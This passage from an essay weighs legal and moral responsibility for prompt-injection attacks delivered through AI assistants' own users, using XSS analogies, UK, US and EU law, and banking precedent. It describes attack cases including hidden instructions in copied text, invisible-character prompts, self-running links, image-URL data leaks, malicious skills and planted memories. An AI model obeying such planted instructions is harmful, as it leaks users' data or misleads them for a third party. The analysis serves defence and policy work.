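Web security has dealt with a similar problem for years. Cross-site scripting, or XSS, means getting code to run inside someone else's website, where it can act as the person who is logged in. In self-XSS, the attacker tricks the victim into running the code. Typically, a scammer promises access to another person's Facebook account and tells the victim to open the browser's developer console, a panel meant for programmers, and paste in a few lines of code. The code then takes over the victim's own account.

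Bounty programmes usually don't pay for self-XSS. Google's general rules exclude flaws that depend on "exceedingly unlikely user interaction", and give the example of a victim who has to type in the harmful code. Google used much the same argument against FireTail.

A company can refuse to pay for a report of an attack and still make the attack harder, as browser makers have done. Firefox and Chrome warn people who try to paste code into the console for the first time, and block the paste until they type "allow pasting". Chrome also deletes the prefix "javascript:" when someone pastes it at the start of the address bar, so that the rest doesn't run as code. Unlike the warning, the deletion works even if the user doesn't stop to think.

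The comparison with self-XSS works best for Alice's unreadable prompt. Like a victim of self-XSS, she can see the text but can't understand it, and she runs it because a stranger promised it would do something useful. A warning about pasting text she doesn't understand might well have helped.

A warning about pasting works less well against Samoilenko's attack than in the developer console. Most people never open the console, so a warning there rarely interrupts anyone with a good reason to paste. But people paste text into assistants all the time, and a warning on every paste would soon become a nuisance. The victim also chooses a harmless paragraph to copy, and the website secretly adds the instructions.

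The comparison with self-XSS is even weaker when the instruction is written in invisible characters. The argument for excluding self-XSS assumes that the victim could have looked at the code and decided not to run it, but a user can't see a hidden instruction. Deleting the hidden characters would resemble Chrome's deletion of the "javascript:" prefix, because both remove something that the user almost never needs.

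A link that runs a prompt is closer to reflected XSS, in which the attacker puts code in a link to a genuine website and a faulty page runs it when the victim opens the link. CoSnitch worked in much the same way, except that the link contained a prompt instead of code. Companies pay for reports of reflected XSS, and Microsoft lists rewards of up to $8,000 for XSS in Copilot. A link that only fills in the prompt, without running it, is more like self-XSS.

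A console also runs any valid code, whereas a model can refuse an instruction, so it is reasonable to expect more protection from an assistant than from a console.

### Arguments about blame

The author of the text has the clearest moral responsibility, at least when the author is a criminal. He is the only one who wants the user harmed. But he may be hard to find, as with the publisher who impersonated a different brand with each of 85 malicious skills. Some authors don't intend any harm. A business that asks an assistant to remember it as a trusted source probably wants more customers and may believe that it deserves them.

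The author of the text is to blame, but the company may be too, just as a landlord who ignored complaints about a broken lock may be partly to blame for a burglary.

The main argument for holding the company responsible is that it can often prevent the harm with the least effort. Legal scholars call such a party the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea associated with Guido Calabresi's work on accident law. If a million users each spend five seconds a day checking what they paste, they spend almost 1,400 hours a day in total and still won't find any invisible characters. The company could write one filter that removes these characters for everyone.

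The argument that the company is responsible is strong for invisible characters, links that run by themselves and pictures loaded from unknown servers. In each case, the company controls the relevant software, and other companies have shown that a fix is possible. Users can't add such a fix to someone else's chatbot.

The case for holding the company responsible is weaker when the attack uses plainly worded instructions that fit the user's task. No company has a reliable way to stop these attacks. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attacks tailored to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. A company can still limit the damage, for instance by having the agent ask the user before it sends login keys to an unknown server, but this makes the agent slower to use. If companies had to pay for every successful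 attack, they might remove features that most people use safely.

A company that can't prevent an attack still decides how much its assistant can do and how to advertise it. It chooses to connect the assistant to users' mail, and it knows more about the risks than they do. These are reasons to make it pay for some of the harm.

The argument for holding users responsible is that they chose to paste the text, click the link or install the skill. Samoilenko agrees that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but thinks the attack still needs a proper fix because users are so easy to trick. He also thought OpenAI shouldn't let ChatGPT display pictures in its answers at all, a fix that would require no action from users.

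How much a user can fairly be blamed depends on what they could have noticed. Someone who installs a skill after it asks them to run a strange program from a password-protected archive has had a fairly clear warning. Someone who pastes an extra paragraph that was visible in the input box has been careless at most, as nearly everyone sometimes is. Someone who pastes invisible instructions can't fairly be called careless, because more care wouldn't have helped.

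The same test partly supports Anthropic's rule about Claude Code. A programmer who switches off approvals knows that the agent will act without asking, so it is fair to expect them to accept some of the risk. But they may not know that a rules file in the project contains hidden instructions.

At work, the employer is often better placed than the employee to prevent these attacks, because it decides which accounts the assistant can search and which skills people may install. In a case like SearchLeak, an employee who clicks a genuine Microsoft link has done very little wrong, even if the employer loses a great deal.

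### Computer misuse through an unwitting person

Criminal law mostly deals with the author. Applying it to these attacks is difficult because the author never logs in to anything; the victim's own assistant reads the victim's data. Several laws nevertheless cover people who cause a computer or another person to act for them.

In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform "any function" with intent to secure access to data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The offence seems to cover the owner of the recipe site who hides an instruction to leak Maria's appointment. He causes the assistant to act, he wants her data and he knows she hasn't agreed to give it to him. Maria commits no offence, because she doesn't intend any unauthorised access.

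Section 3 of the same act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, and doing an act includes "causing an act to be done". Section 3A covers people who make or supply tools for these offences, including data in electronic form. A person who posts a malicious prompt could therefore be guilty before anyone pastes it, if a prosecutor can prove the necessary intent.

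In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information. A defendant could argue that the access was authorised, since Maria's assistant was allowed to read her chats. The prosecutor's best reply is section 2(b) of title 18 of the US Code. Under that section, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had done it himself, provided that the act would be an offence if he or someone else did it directly. The site's owner would have committed an offence by breaking into Maria's account to read the same chat, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that comparison.

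EU law may not cover some of these attacks. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish intentional access to a computer system without right, but only if the offender infringes a security measure. An attacker whose text arrives in the user's message may not have infringed one. Schwartzman got round a check on web addresses, and a court might count that as infringing a security measure, but the check restricts what leaves the system, not who gets in. Article 5, which covers altering data without right, has no such condition and could cover planting a false note in a saved memory. Member states can also criminalise more than the directive requires.

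Skills that install password-stealing software are the easiest cases. They are malware, and a prosecutor wouldn't need a theory about language models.

### Hidden promotion

Consumer law applies better to the businesses behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, 2005/29/EC, prohibits traders from hiding the commercial intent of a practice if it isn't clear from the context. The ban applies only if the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they wouldn't otherwise take.

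A button that offers a summary and also asks the assistant to remember the shop as a trusted source could meet the first condition. The shop could reply that everything on its website is obviously commercial, and that the full request appears in the input box if the assistant waits for the user to send it. But the button's label mentions only the summary, and the recommendation comes from an assistant that the user thinks of as independent.

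The second condition is harder to show, because nobody has measured whether the buttons change what people buy. The directive doesn't require proof that a particular customer was misled, only that the practice is likely to have this effect. Tests of planted memories by Pulipaka and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it is.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including paid promotion presented as editorial content and search results that hide payment for a higher position. Neither fits well, since the shop hasn't paid the assistant's maker anything.

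The United States has a broader rule in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also covers hidden commercial intent, and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The money-radar skill looks like a stronger case than the buttons, because its publisher earned a commission on the agent's recommendations. If the publisher didn't tell users about the commission, the commercial intent was hidden and the financial interest is easy to prove.

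### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. It is unclear how this will work for an assistant launched years ago and updated every few weeks, although the new directive can treat a substantially modified product as a new one.

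The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals mention AI systems and software that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the relevant cybersecurity requirements. Pasting text from a website into an assistant is clearly a foreseeable use.

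Article 13 covers both the attacker's role and the user's. A company's liability isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. So if the assistant was defective, its maker can't reduce its liability by blaming whoever wrote the instructions, though it may try to recover what it pays from that person.

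A court may reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person was also at fault. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Pasting a text without reading it might count as negligence in some cases, but it would be hard to call someone negligent for pasting invisible characters. The company can't avoid liability under the directive through a clause in its terms of service that makes users responsible for everything they paste.

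However, the directive wouldn't apply to most of the attacks described so far, because it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. A company whose assistant leaks Maria's appointment or her password would therefore owe her nothing under the directive.

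Some attacks could cause damage that it does cover. Jordà suggested that pasted text could make an agent delete someone's Google Drive files. If those were family photos with no backup, their owner might have a claim. Cahyono's tests suggest that a user could even die after following an answer that left out a carbon monoxide warning because of a planted memory. The family would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the death, though in technically complex cases a court can presume either if it is likely enough.

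The directive may not apply at all to people who write free skills. It doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals exclude mere information. A skill that contains only a page of instructions might be software or information, and the directive doesn't clearly settle which.

For leaked personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more useful. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial and other harm, unless the organisation proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

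In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a cyberattack against Bulgaria's tax authority, in case C-340/21. It held that an organisation isn't excused merely because a third party obtained the data, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can itself be harm that deserves compensation. The attack didn't involve AI, but a similar argument could apply to a company that left a known leak open in its assistant. The company would probably reply that the user sent the instruction.

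### What courts and regulators have decided

As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on who is responsible for a user-delivered attack on an AI assistant. One reason is that most known attacks are demonstrations without a victim. Another is that someone whose data leaked through the address of an invisible picture may never find out, and the loss may be too small to sue over.

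The nearest legal dispute is *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in July 2023. Fraudsters had persuaded a British couple to transfer £700,000 to accounts abroad. The bank had received genuine instructions from its customer, just as an assistant receives a stranger's text under a genuine user tag. The court held that the bank's basic duty was to carry out its customer's instructions promptly, and that it had no duty to question whether a fraudster had deceived the customer into giving them.

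Regulators then moved much of the cost to the banks. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness, but it can't use that exception against a vulnerable customer.

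A similar scheme for assistants would be harder to run. Stolen money has a definite value and goes to an account at a known bank, while a leaked conversation has no obvious price and may go to a server that nobody can trace. But the banks also had a stronger reason for following the instruction, because a bank usually sees little more than an amount and an account number, while an assistant has the whole text, including the part that the user never read.
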